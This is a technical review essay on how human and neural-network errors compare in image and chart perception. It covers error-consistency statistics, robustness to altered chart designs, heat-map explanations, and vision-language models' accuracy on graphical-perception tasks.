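When every answer is either right or wrong, researchers can check whether two observers fail on the same items. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed doing this with error consistency (κ), a measure adapted from Cohen's kappa, which is a measure of agreement from 1960.

Suppose a person names the object correctly in 90 of 100 photographs and a network in 80. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 percent of the photographs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 percent. They would therefore agree on 74 percent by chance. Suppose they actually agree on 80:

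| Result | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 72 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 18 |
| Only the network right | 5 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Total agreement | 80 | 74 |

Error consistency divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.23

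A κ of 0 means the two observers agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same items. A negative κ means they share fewer errors than they would by chance.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers an intuitive way to read κ when two observers are equally accurate. In its model, the second observer copies the first one's result, right or wrong, on a share p of the items and answers the rest independently. If chance agreement is E, the two agree on p + (1 − p)E of the items. Subtracting E and dividing by 1 − E gives κ, which equals p. A κ of 0.23 is therefore what an observer would get by copying 23 percent of the results.

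When accuracies differ, κ can't reach 1. In the example, the network makes 20 errors and the person makes 10, so they must disagree on at least 10 photographs. The highest possible agreement is therefore 90 percent, which gives a κ of 0.62. If only one observer makes errors, observed and expected agreement both equal that observer's accuracy, so κ is 0. If neither makes errors, κ is undefined.

Error consistency also treats all wrong answers alike. If a person mistakes a bear for a dog and a network mistakes it for a truck, the measure counts them as agreeing. Even a high κ would not prove that two observers work the same way.

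### The human-human ceiling

People don't all make the same errors, and the same person may get an image wrong one day and right the next. Researchers therefore calculate κ for each pair of people who judged the same items, and the average over all pairs is the human-human ceiling. A network with a κ of 0.3 is well below a ceiling of 0.6, but if the ceiling is 0.3, the network's errors resemble a person's as much as another person's do.

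The ceiling, which is how well people agree with one another, is a benchmark rather than a mathematical limit. A model that predicts what most people do could agree with individuals more closely than that, because it would make none of the mistakes particular to each person.

### People and networks on altered photographs

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to 16 CNNs trained on ImageNet and to CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system. Ten people had seen each image for 200 milliseconds and chosen one of 16 categories. In one set of 1,280 images, each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An answer counted as right if it named the shape.

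| Pair of observers | κ on the shape-texture images |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| Person and AlexNet, a CNN from 2012 | 0.080 |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 |
| Person and CORnet-S | 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 and CORnet-S | 0.711 |

The networks' errors were very similar to one another's but barely agreed with people's. On line drawings, the highest agreement between two networks was 0.793, between one with 18 layers and one with 121. Networks that did better on ImageNet were somewhat closer to people on silhouettes, but no closer on the shape-texture images or the line drawings. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and CNNs very likely use different strategies.

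However, some of these scores had to be low because people and networks differed in accuracy. On average, people named the shape in 78 percent of the shape-texture images, and ResNet-50 did so in 18 percent. With a gap that large, κ can reach only about 0.12, so the score of 0.068 is more than half the maximum. People and networks still differ on these images, but mainly in accuracy, because people usually answered by shape while the networks relied much more on texture.

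*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this problem because the people and networks it compared were similarly accurate. On small photographs from ten categories, three sets of human labels were 82 to 83 percent correct, and 13 networks scored 84.5 to 90 percent. The networks still tended to make the same mistakes as one another, but different mistakes from people. This held when the researchers varied the training labels and the basic network design.

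Liu and colleagues then sorted the photographs by difficulty. When they measured difficulty by how much the networks agreed with one another, the accuracy of a further network rose steeply from hard images to easy ones (slope 1.00), but people's accuracy hardly rose (slope 0.08). When they measured it by how long people took or how much people disagreed, both people and networks did worse on the harder images. Images that are hard for people are therefore usually hard for networks too, but many images that are hard for networks are easy for people.

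By 2021, the gap had partly narrowed on altered photographs. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered photographs, including sketches and blurred and rotated images. They compared these answers with those of 52 networks. CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, had the highest average κ with people, at 0.281, compared with 0.165 for AlexNet. The most accurate network, Noisy Student, got 83 percent of the images right but had a κ of only 0.169.

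The progress came mostly on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and the shape-texture images. On these, more accurate networks made more human-like errors. On the other 12, the gap stayed large and greater accuracy did not narrow it. The limit on κ may explain part of this pattern. People were more accurate than the networks on the five sets, so a better network came closer to human accuracy and could reach a higher κ. On the other 12, the best networks were already more accurate than people, so any further improvement took them further from human accuracy.

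Geirhos and colleagues also found that training data affected shared errors more than network design did. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same photographs, and a κ of 0.10 with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. Networks trained on the same charts may therefore make similar errors because of the charts rather than because all CNNs read charts alike.

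### How certain the scores are

A κ based on few items can change a great deal by chance. In the example with 100 photographs, if one more of the network's 20 errors fell on a photograph that the person also missed, κ would rise from 0.23 to 0.31. Many studies nevertheless reported κ without confidence intervals.

Klein and colleagues calculate intervals for κ with the bootstrap. They resample the images at random many times, recalculate κ each time, and take the middle 95 percent of the values as the interval. For benchmarks that average κ over many people and conditions, they repeat the whole calculation, including the averaging, for each resample.

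Klein and colleagues also used the copying model to simulate observers with a known κ and find how many images an experiment needs. With 400 images and a true κ of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer, and images hard enough that accuracy is around 75 percent and no higher than 90.

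When the 2021 results were recalculated with intervals, people still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. The gap between people and networks is therefore probably real. Its size is less certain, partly because people have similar accuracies and so can reach a higher κ with one another than with most networks. The method also resamples images, not people, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with a different group of people. Only four people judged most of the image sets.

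The ranking of the networks was less secure, because each network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. Over 10,000 redraws, the new rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.88 with the original. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 94 percent of pairs kept their order on average. The paper gives 88 percent, which is a misreading of τ. The ranking can separate good networks from bad ones, but not networks with similar scores.

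Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain, uses the same human data. Its individual answers were not available, so Klein and colleagues estimated the intervals by simulation. CLIP came first again, but any of the top ten could have been second.

### Near-zero correlations on bar charts

Jiang and colleagues correlated people's errors on bar charts with those of networks and found correlations of 0.01 in the ratio experiment and −0.02 in the height experiment, neither significantly different from zero. They took this as a sign that people and networks make different errors, and noted that networks agreed much more with one another.

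The comparison with other networks is misleading because the high correlations between networks, up to 0.98 on average, were between their answers, not their errors. Any two fairly accurate readers give similar answers because both follow the true ratio. With the average errors in this study, the answers of people and networks would correlate at about 0.9 even if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation of 0.01 between people and networks must therefore refer to errors, although the paper doesn't define it exactly.

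The paper also does not explain how the researchers paired people's errors with the networks' errors, which is a problem because people and networks mostly read different charts. In the height experiment, people saw three heights, while each run tested the network on 16 of 80. A run therefore included only 0.6 of people's heights on average, or three matches over five runs. In the ratio experiment, if each of the 23 ratio bins for people counted as one data point, any correlation between about −0.4 and 0.4 could be due to chance.

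Noise in people's answers would also push the correlation towards zero. Each pair of heights in each chart type had only about eight human judgments. An average error of 5.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 7 if the errors follow a bell curve, so the average of eight judgments would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. That is nearly twice the average error of the best-trained networks, 1.3 points.

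The networks' errors may be too small and too random to compare with people's. Suppose that 10 percent of the variation in people's errors and 20 percent of that in the networks' errors would recur if they read the same charts again. Even if the recurring parts matched perfectly, the expected correlation between the two sets of errors would be only √(0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.14.

A near-zero correlation is therefore weak evidence that people and networks process charts differently. Similar readers could produce the same result if they had too few charts in common or if noise hid the pattern. It would help to know how strongly people's errors correlate with other people's, but Jiang and colleagues don't report this. Researchers could measure it by splitting the people into two random halves, averaging each half's errors on each chart and correlating the averages. They could do the same with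 separate training runs of the network. If the halves correlated at 0.6 for both people and networks, a correlation of 0.01 between people and networks would be strong evidence of a difference. It would be almost no evidence if the two halves of the people correlated at only 0.05.

Error consistency alone would not solve the problem. To use it on the ratio task, researchers have to choose a cutoff for counting an answer as right, such as an error of at most 5 points. If people were right on half the charts and a network on 99 percent, κ could not exceed 0.02. One solution is to use each reader's own median error as the cutoff, so that both are right half the time. κ would then show whether the charts that are hard for one are also hard for the other, if their errors are repeatable.

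### Grouping shapes and colours

Athreya and Malladi compared newer models with people on tasks that come before reading a chart. For instance, a reader has to see which marks belong together before using a legend. The tasks covered two principles of Gestalt psychology, which studies how people see separate parts as wholes. Closure is completing a shape from partial information, and similarity is grouping things that look or seem alike. All the human data came from earlier studies.

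| Task | Test images | Human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object in a black silhouette, from 16 options | 80 | Individual answers of ten people |
| Choose the odd one out of three coloured marks | 120 | Judgments from 20 online workers |
| Count the colours in a scatterplot | 40 | A published limit of 6 to 12 colours |
| Choose the odd one out of three photographed objects | 500 | People's most common choice |

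The 45 models included 15 encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers but don't answer in words. For the odd-one-out tasks, the researchers paired the two items with the most similar numbers and counted the third as the encoder's choice. For silhouettes and counting, they fitted a simple readout on separate images. The other 30 models answered in text. Seven had public weights, and 23 were closed models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

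Athreya and Malladi calculated κ on silhouettes against all ten people at once. Let m be 1 if the model is right on an image and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the share of people who are right. Then κ equals 2 × Cov(m, p) / (1 − expected agreement). Cov(m, p) is positive when the model tends to be right on the images that most people get right.

People were right on 72 percent of the silhouettes on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four models reached the human-human ceiling of 0.489: Claude Opus 4.6 (0.589), GPT-5.4 (0.536), GPT-5.5 (0.510) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.493). The median for the other 30 models that beat human accuracy was 78 percent of the ceiling.

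The ceiling is an average over 45 pairs of people, and the values for those pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Because Athreya and Malladi scored the models against the whole group, they also scored each person against the other nine. The average was almost the same, 0.487, and the person most like the others scored 0.616. Claude Opus 4.6's score was therefore within the human range.

The test used only 80 images, so the exact counts are less certain than the general pattern. For 21 of the 34 models that beat people, the confidence interval for accuracy included the human average. Several models just missed the ceiling, such as Gemini 3 Flash at 0.482, and a different set of silhouettes could easily have changed which ones reached it. But the models' accuracy was clearly a poor guide to how closely their errors matched people's. Of two similar encoders, SigLIP got 84 percent of the silhouettes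 right and had a κ of 0.365, while CLIP got 75 percent right and had a κ of 0.453.

A separate score measured how often a model gave people's most common answer, even when that answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 matched the most common answer on 81 percent of the silhouettes and the correct answer on 78 percent, so it made some of the same specific mistakes as people. SigLIP matched the correct answer more often (84 percent) than the most common one (75 percent).

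Models that resembled people on one task often didn't on another. The table's odd-one-out columns show how often a model made the same choice as people, and the counting column shows how often its count was correct.

| Model | Silhouettes (κ) | Odd colour out | Counting colours | Odd object out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.589 | 54% | 28% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.510 | 74% | 72% | 56% |
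| CLIP | 0.453 | 51% | 38% | 50% |
| DINOv2 | 0.441 | 70% | 53% | 43% |
| BEiT | 0.172 | 51% | 93% | 39% |
| Always choosing the best position | – | 35% | – | 39% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human-like errors on silhouettes but was barely above chance on objects. DINOv2 was the best encoder on colours and CLIP the best on objects. Across all 45 models, rankings on different tasks had correlations of 0.15 to 0.62. BEiT counted colours best of all the models shown but did worst on silhouettes. No model family's counting accuracy reproduced the human limit of 6 to 12 colours.

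Some of these differences may come from how the models answered. None of the seven text-answering models with public weights scored above chance on objects, and several gave nearly the same position every time. Most encoders did better, but they did not have to process a question or put an answer into words, so the low scores don't prove that the text-answering models failed to detect the similarities.

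Only the silhouette task had both a correct answer and individual people's responses, so Athreya and Malladi could not calculate error consistency for coloured marks or scatterplots. They also left out complete charts, because adding axes or a legend would have made the images different from those people had judged.

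## Testing both on chart designs the network has not seen

Moving a chart's title or thickening the outlines of its bars does not change the ratio between two bars, so a reader who compares the bars should give the same answer before and after. Changing the design is therefore a stronger test than adding more images of the same kind, on which a network can do well by using a shortcut.

If every bar in the training images starts at the same row of pixels, a network can work out a bar's length from the row where it ends, without finding where it starts. Moving the bars up or down would expose this shortcut, but testing on more images from the same program would not, because their bars start at the same row. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) compares networks that rely on shortcuts to a student who learns by rote and looks excellent until the exam gets harder. For photographs,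 *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) defines this kind of change as one in which the distribution of images, P(X), changes but the right answer for a given image, P(Y|X), stays the same.

### Moving a single bar

Haehn and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2018, using single marks instead of whole charts. They trained one VGG19 on bars that varied only in length. They trained three more networks on bars that also varied in vertical position, then also in horizontal position, then also in line width. They tested each network on all four sets of images.

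The network trained on length alone scored −0.73 on images like those it was trained on. Its score rose to 2.54 when the bars also shifted vertically and to 3.88 when they shifted horizontally as well. The table converts all the scores into errors, as a percentage of the range of possible answers.

| Variation in the test images | Trained on length only | Trained with vertical shifts added | Trained with horizontal shifts added | Trained with line width added |
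|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| + vertical shifts | 5.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| + horizontal shifts | 15 | 9.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| + line width | 13 | 10 | 9.7 | 0.6 |

Each network was accurate on every variation it had trained on and inaccurate on all the others. Even the network that had learned to read bars anywhere in the image was off by almost 10 percent when the lines became thicker or thinner. The last column shows that VGG19 could learn to read all these bars with almost no loss of accuracy, but only when it trained on all the variations.

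Area estimates worsened much less. A network trained on shapes in one place was off by 0.8 percent there and by 2.8 percent when the shapes moved in both directions. This fits Haehn and colleagues' suggestion that networks estimate area by adding up pixels, since a shape has the same number of pixels wherever it is.

### The GRAPE charts

Cui and colleagues extended this test to realistic bar charts. They built a dataset called GRAPE (for "graphical perception") with Vega-Lite, a program that draws charts from a written specification, so they could change one property of a chart and keep the rest the same. The charts have axes, labels, titles and colours, so they measure 150 by 150 pixels instead of 100 by 100.

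For each of the five chart types from 1984, the researchers made 60,000 training images, 20,000 for validation and 20,000 for an in-distribution test. Bar values ran from 10 to 93 and followed several patterns, such as peaks, long tails and waves. To vary the colours, they sorted 140 named colours by lightness and took backgrounds from the lightest quarter, outlines from the darkest and bars from a group in between. However, every title was centred, and properties such as bar width and outline width did not vary within a chart type.

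They then altered nine properties, one at a time and usually in six steps, with 1,000 images for each step and chart type. This gave 266,000 test images, which seem to include about 45,000 unaltered charts for comparison.

The network was ResNet152 with the AdamW settings that had worked best on the simpler charts. On unaltered charts it was off by only 0.05 to 0.14 points. The altered charts had very different effects:

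| Property | Change | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Title position | Up to 45% of the image width to either side | Almost none, except on types 2 and 5 at the far left |
| Title size | Larger or smaller | Almost none |
| Background colour | Darker | Score of about 4.0 on every type after a drop of 15 in lightness |
| Bar colour | Lighter or darker | Small at first; large changes hurt types 2, 4 and 5 most |
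| Outline colour | Lighter | Small at first; large changes hurt types 2, 4 and 5 most |
| Outline width | One pixel thicker or thinner | Score on type 2 rises from −2.5 to 4.0 |
| Bar width | Wider or narrower | Large errors after small changes |
| Dot position | Elsewhere in the same bar | Large errors after small changes, except on type 2 |
| Bar length | Values of 1–9 and 94–100 | Score above 4.0 on types 1 and 3, below 2.0 on types 2 and 4 |

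A score of 4.0 is an error of about 16 points, so thickening the outline by one pixel made the network's error on type 2 about 300 times as large. The change in the bars' apparent heights is too small to explain this. If the thicker outline made each bar look a pixel taller, bars of 30 and 60 pixels would appear as 31 and 61, and the ratio would rise from 50 percent to about 51.

Moving the dots did little harm to the network's accuracy on Type 2, probably because the marked segments there are always the two at the bottom, so the network could ignore the dots. In the other types it had to find the dots to know which bars to compare. Changing bar length, unlike changing the other eight properties, also changes the numbers, so a failure there is partly the familiar problem of values outside the training range.

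Cui and colleagues concluded that their networks "have not truly learned how to solve the ratio estimation task". The results support this for networks trained on these charts. A reader who compared the lengths of the bars would need to find them first, but would have no reason to make mistakes because the background was slightly darker.

### People on the same charts

Cui and colleagues tested 120 people aged 18 to 45 in a laboratory to see whether the changes also disrupted people's judgments. Participants viewed the charts on a colour-calibrated screen about 60 centimetres away. Because 266,000 charts were too many for a person to judge, the researchers split the study into two phases.

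In the first phase, five groups of 20 people each judged one chart type. Everyone saw five unaltered charts and then versions of those five with the largest change to each of eight properties, which made 45 charts. The researchers left out title size because it had hardly affected the network. They then picked the three combinations of chart type and property that had affected people most. In the second phase, 20 new people judged 75 charts covering every step of those three changes. The researchers reasoned that if people coped with the worst cases, they would cope with the rest.

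The researchers measured the effect of a change by the MLAE deviation:

ΔMLAE = MLAE on the altered charts − MLAE on the unaltered charts

People were significantly less accurate than the network on unaltered charts of every type. But their deviations were smaller at every step of the three changes that affected them most, and with some changes, such as a different outline colour, they were more accurate than the network. Bar length affected people significantly more than any other property, whereas the network's deviation differed significantly between every pair of properties. In interviews, most people said they had not noticed the changes but had found it hard to judge two bars whose lengths were very similar or very different.

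The deviation measure favours people because it is a difference between logarithms. A network whose error rises from 0.05 points to 1 has a deviation of 2.7, while a person whose error rises from 5 points to 16 has a deviation of only 1.7. The network would count as less robust although it was still far more accurate. Even if a person who starts at 5 points were off by 100 points on every chart, their deviation would be only 4.3, yet the network's deviation for a darker background was about 6. The cases in which people became more accurate than the network are therefore better evidence than the deviations.

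People made larger errors on charts with values of 1 to 9 and 94 to 100, but these charts contain tiny bars and extreme ratios, which may be harder to judge even when the range of bar lengths is familiar. The larger errors therefore don't show that an unfamiliar range confused people.

The study may also have been too small to detect slight effects. For each change in the first phase, it collected 100 human judgments per chart type, five from each person. People may have been slightly worse with narrow bars, for example, without the results showing it, though an effect as large as the network's would have been hard to miss. Cui and colleagues plan a larger study.

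### Where the network looks

Cui and colleagues tried to explain the failures with Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions that raised a network's output. It usually works on the feature maps of the last layer of filters. For each map A_f, the program calculates how much the output s would rise if each cell of the map increased slightly, and averages this over all the cells to get a weight α_f. The heat map is then

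max(0, Σ α_f A_f)

calculated cell by cell and enlarged to the size of the image.

On type 2 charts, the heat maps highlighted the marked segments. On the other types, they mostly highlighted regions irrelevant to the task, and making the bars slightly wider could change the map completely. The researchers also measured the overlap between the bright region and the marked bars on type 1 charts, dividing the area they shared by the total area that either covered. The average was close to zero on both familiar and altered charts. The researchers concluded that, if Grad-CAM is accurate, the network might be relying on other regions, but noted that experts disagree about how well such methods work.

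The network's accuracy is a strong reason to doubt these maps. The ratio depends only on the two marked bars, and the other bars vary. A network that is off by a tenth of a point must therefore be using the marked bars, despite the near-zero overlap.

One possible cause is the step that replaces negative values with zero. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, describe this step as standard practice for showing which parts of an image favour a category such as "dog". But making the larger bar taller lowers the ratio, so a heat map that keeps only the parts that raise the answer may leave out one of the two bars.

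Another is the coarseness of the maps. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out that a heat map can't show anything finer than one cell of the feature map, and estimate that an object should cover at least about four cells. The last layer of a standard ResNet152 would divide a 150-pixel image into a 5 by 5 grid. Two bars 6 pixels wide and 50 tall would together cover less than one cell, so even a map centred on the right bars would overlap poorly with their outlines.

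Draelos and Carin found another flaw in Grad-CAM. Averaging gradients over the cells can make it highlight places the network did not use. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient. The flaw probably matters less here because, according to Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, the two methods give the same map for the last block of a ResNet, where the gradient is the same in every cell.

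A better way to test heat maps is to hide the regions they highlight and measure how the network's output changes. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven methods this way on a network that classifies breast scans. They hid parts of each scan, starting with those the heat map rated most important, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Grad-CAM was one of the two best methods, so its heat maps can carry information. But the ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers hid the parts. When they painted them an extreme black, confidence fell almost as fast when they hid parts in random order as when they followed Grad-CAM's ranking, probably because the black patches were so unlike the network's training images.

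Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some other explanation methods, including the widely used SHAP, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The altered charts test the network in this way, so they are better evidence than the heat maps of what disturbs it. A similar test could change the height of one unmarked bar and check whether the estimate changes. Such a chart would still resemble the training images, unlike one with a blacked-out region.

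### Training on altered charts

An obvious remedy is data augmentation, which means including altered charts in the training. Cui and colleagues trained networks from scratch on different combinations of changes. One combination used values from 1 to 100 and bars 4 to 8 pixels wide. The networks became robust to the changes they had trained on, and all of them handled a moved title. They still did badly on other changes, especially moved dots.

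The same thing had happened earlier with photographs. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Networks trained on one distortion beat people on it by a wide margin. But a network trained on images with scattered black and white pixels did no better than chance on images with uniform grey noise, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

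Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on eight kinds of image, leaving out one kind of noise. These networks got 11 to 14 percent of images with that noise right. Guessing would get about 6 percent right, and a network trained on that noise got over 70 percent right.

Cui and colleagues concluded that augmentation cannot close the gap between networks and people, because nobody can train on every possible variation. This goes further than their evidence. They showed that training a network on a few added variations doesn't protect it against others, which leaves open what much broader training would do.

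### Marking the bars for the network

Cui and colleagues also gave the network a mask, an extra image layer in which the two marked bars are white and everything else is black. With masks, the heat maps overlapped much more with the bars, so the coarse grid can't be the only reason for the earlier near-zero scores. The network also became more robust to a moved title and to changes in background and bar colour, but it remained sensitive to the width of the bars and outlines. On bar lengths outside the training range, it scored 2.28, an error of about 4.7 points.

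The researchers saw this as a sign that masks help with colour and texture but not with shape. A simpler possibility is that the network reads the ratio from the mask alone, since a complete mask is a clean drawing of just the two bars that matter. Changing the background colour doesn't alter the mask but widening the bars does, so this would produce the same pattern of successes and failures.

Two further results fit this interpretation. Removing the dots from the chart made no difference when the network had a complete mask. Training failed altogether when the mask showed only the dots, and the error was about 20 points when a small blurred spot replaced each dot, so the rough positions of the bars were not enough. The complete masks therefore solved much of the problem for the network by separating the bars from the rest of the chart, and someone would have to make a mask for every new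 chart.

### Whether the comparison is fair

The laboratory participants had probably seen thousands of charts with varied titles, outlines and bar widths. The network was trained on many colours and numbers but only one basic layout for each chart type, so even a thicker outline was new to it. The test may therefore have compared experience rather than ability.

The 2018 results support this objection. VGG19 failed on shifted bars after training on bars in one place, but read them almost perfectly after training on shifted ones. If Cui and colleagues had varied all nine properties in training, their network would probably have read all the altered charts well too. But the test would then no longer have been out-of-distribution, so it would not have shown how the network handles anything new.

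Geirhos and colleagues answered a similar objection for photographs. People have seen rain, snow and fog, but many of the exact distortions in the experiment were new to them, and they still recognised the objects better than the networks did. The human advantage therefore doesn't depend on having seen each distortion before, though a lifetime of varied visual experience could still have produced the general ability.

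Wichmann and Geirhos report that networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human robustness on altered photographs, although none matched people on blurred ones. The networks may already have seen some of these alterations in training. Li and colleagues found noisy and blurred pictures in a large collection of web images used for training. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that should be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures.

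They tested 58 networks and 19 people on these images. The best networks matched or beat the best people on most distortions, but people did better than every network on the strongest version of a distortion that broke the picture into bent vertical lines. Comparing the best of 58 networks with the best of 19 people somewhat favours the networks. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that artificial networks will always fail on unfamiliar images.

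The GRAPE results show that an error of a tenth of a point on familiar charts is almost no guide to accuracy on charts with slightly different outlines. Anyone who wants to extract numbers from published charts has to deal with this, whatever the cause. The results also show that 60,000 solved examples of one layout did not teach the network to compare lengths in general. The fairness objection offers a possible explanation, so the results don't show that CNNs are incapable of reading unfamiliar charts, or that human vision has some mechanism CNNs lack.

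To answer the objection, researchers would have to train a network on charts that vary widely in eight of the nine properties, test it on changes to the ninth, and repeat this with each property left out in turn. They should keep the number of training images the same, so that only their variety changes. People would judge the same test charts, along with some designs strange enough to be new to them too. If the error on the missing property fell steadily as more of the others varied, narrow training would be the likely cause of the original failure. If the error stayed near 16 points however much the others varied, lack of experience would be a much weaker explanation.

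## Results for transformers and vision-language models

People can now get a number from a chart by showing the image to a vision-language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and asking for it. Some findings about CNNs also hold for these models, at least for the versions tested by 2025. Small changes in chart design make them less accurate, and the charts that are hard for them often differ from those that are hard for people. It is much less clear whether they also outperform people on the ratio task, as CNNs do. One study reports that they do, but it probably scored their answers in the wrong units.

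### How the newer models differ

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer updates every patch's list by mixing in the lists of other patches, using weights calculated from their contents. This step, called self-attention, lets a transformer relate two distant bars in its first layer. A CNN's first filters each cover only a few pixels, so it combines information from the two bars only in later layers.

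A vision-language model usually has an image encoder of this kind. A language model receives the encoder's output and the question, then writes its answer as text. Even a numerical answer such as "0.62" is therefore a string of characters, not the output of a unit trained to estimate ratios.

A CNN trained on 60,000 solved charts has practised the task it is tested on, and its score shows what one design can learn from those images. A prompted model gets only instructions, much like the people tested in 1984, but its developers have trained it on an enormous number of images and texts, and outsiders don't know how many charts these included. Its score also depends on whether it interprets the question correctly, gets the arithmetic right and answers in the requested form. The result applies only to one version of a product, which the developer may replace within months.

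### Transformers trained from scratch

In a study published in *Computers & Graphics* in October 2025, Poonam and colleagues trained three vision transformers on the five experiments from the 2018 study. They used the original vision transformer, CvT, which adds the filtering step of a CNN, and Swin, which limits self-attention to small windows that shift from layer to layer. The researchers drew the images by the 2018 rules but enlarged them from 100 to 224 pixels, the standard input size for these networks. They took the human scores from the 1984 and 2018 studies instead of testing new people.

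On single marks, Swin did best, with an average error score of 0.95, or 1.8 points. People averaged 3.78, or about 14 points. (The paper gives people's average as 3.16, but its table lists that as the perceptron's score.) CvT was off by 21 points, not much better than guessing. Pretraining on photographs cut CvT's error to about 3 points but made Swin worse. Swin's errors also grew when marks moved or changed width in ways missing from its training images, which was VGG19's main weakness too.

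On the ratio task, Swin did no better than guessing on any of the five chart types. Neither training on four times as many images nor drawing them at full size instead of enlarging them helped. But when Poonam and colleagues cut the images into smaller patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the original transformer's error fell from 5.05 (33 points) to 2.14 (4.3 points), close to people's average of 2.01. The paper's text reports no improvement from smaller patches, although its table shows this one.

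This is a single score, and the same change made the network worse at single marks. Still, it suggests that, as with the CNNs of 2018, the failure on the ratio task came from the set-up rather than the kind of network.

### Prompted models on the 1984 tasks

In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Llama 3.2-Vision on the same five experiments, giving the models only instructions. They also fine-tuned Llama, training it further on 5,000 solved images per task. Each test had 55 images. The human scores came from the 1984, 2010 and 2018 studies.

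On the ratio task, where lower scores are better, the prompted models scored between −1.85 and −1.61 and the fine-tuned models between −1.63 and −1.48. People scored between 1.40 and 2.72 in 1984, so the researchers concluded that both kinds of model outperform people.

The models' answers were almost certainly left as ratios by mistake, when they should have been converted to percentages. The prompts asked for a ratio from 0 to 1, and the models' average errors were 0.17 to 0.29. If these were percentage points, the models would have been accurate to a small fraction of a pixel. As ratios, they are errors of 17 to 29 percentage points, which is no better than giving the same answer for every chart.

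The bar and pie results have the same problem. After conversion, the fine-tuned models' typical error was about 5 points for bars and 17 for pies, compared with about 2 and 4 for people, so these models read the charts worse than people, not better. All the models except Llama without fine-tuning were still more accurate on bars than on pies, as people and CNNs are.

Jenna Kang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception: Alignment of Vision-Language Models to Human Performance*, prompted GPT-4o-mini with 315 charts for seven tasks from the 1984 and 2010 studies. In the best conditions, task difficulty for the model correlated at 0.90 with task difficulty for people. These conditions combined the standard charts with colour cues or prompts that included explanations.

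The model's accuracy fell by up to 41 percent when the design changed but the numbers stayed the same, for example when separate segments were made to touch. CNNs have a similar weakness on altered charts. People might also have trouble with these changes, and the researchers were still running studies to find out.

### Accuracy by encoding and task

In *EncQA*, a study done at Apple, Mukherjee, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,250 questions about computer-generated charts. They counted a numerical answer as correct if it was within 5 percent of the true value. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered correctly. For hue and shape, the questions were about the number of marks of each colour or shape in the chart.

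| Task | Position | Length | Area | Lightness | Hue | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one value | 54 | 38 | 20 | 16 | 96 | 96 |
| List the items above or below a limit | 84 | 91 | 79 | 76 | 26 | 50 |
| Find the largest or smallest | 93 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 96 |
| Find the outlier | 88 | 96 | 85 | 98 | 50 | 50 |
| Calculate an average | 26 | 40 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose the chart with the higher average | 70 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 28 |
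| Say whether two variables are correlated | 96 | 51 | 75 | 70 | – | – |
| Choose the chart with the stronger correlation | 100 | 82 | 52 | 56 | – | – |

GPT-4o almost always found the largest or smallest mark but often couldn't read a value. It read position best, then length, area and lightness, which is also their order in the 1984 ranking for people. The cause may not be the same as in people, though, because the area and lightness charts required a legend, while the position and length charts had an axis.

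The low scores for reading values are hard to interpret because the study had no human subjects. An answer counted as correct if it was within about 2.5 units of the true value, a margin narrow enough that many people might miss it too. The values clustered around 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so answering 50 every time would be right about 38 percent of the time. GPT-4o did no better than that on length.

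OpenAI's o1, which reasons in text before it answers, was no better than GPT-4o at reading values, but it was far better at averaging counts, getting 78 percent right for colours and 56 percent for shapes. The extra reasoning apparently helped with the steps that come after reading the chart.

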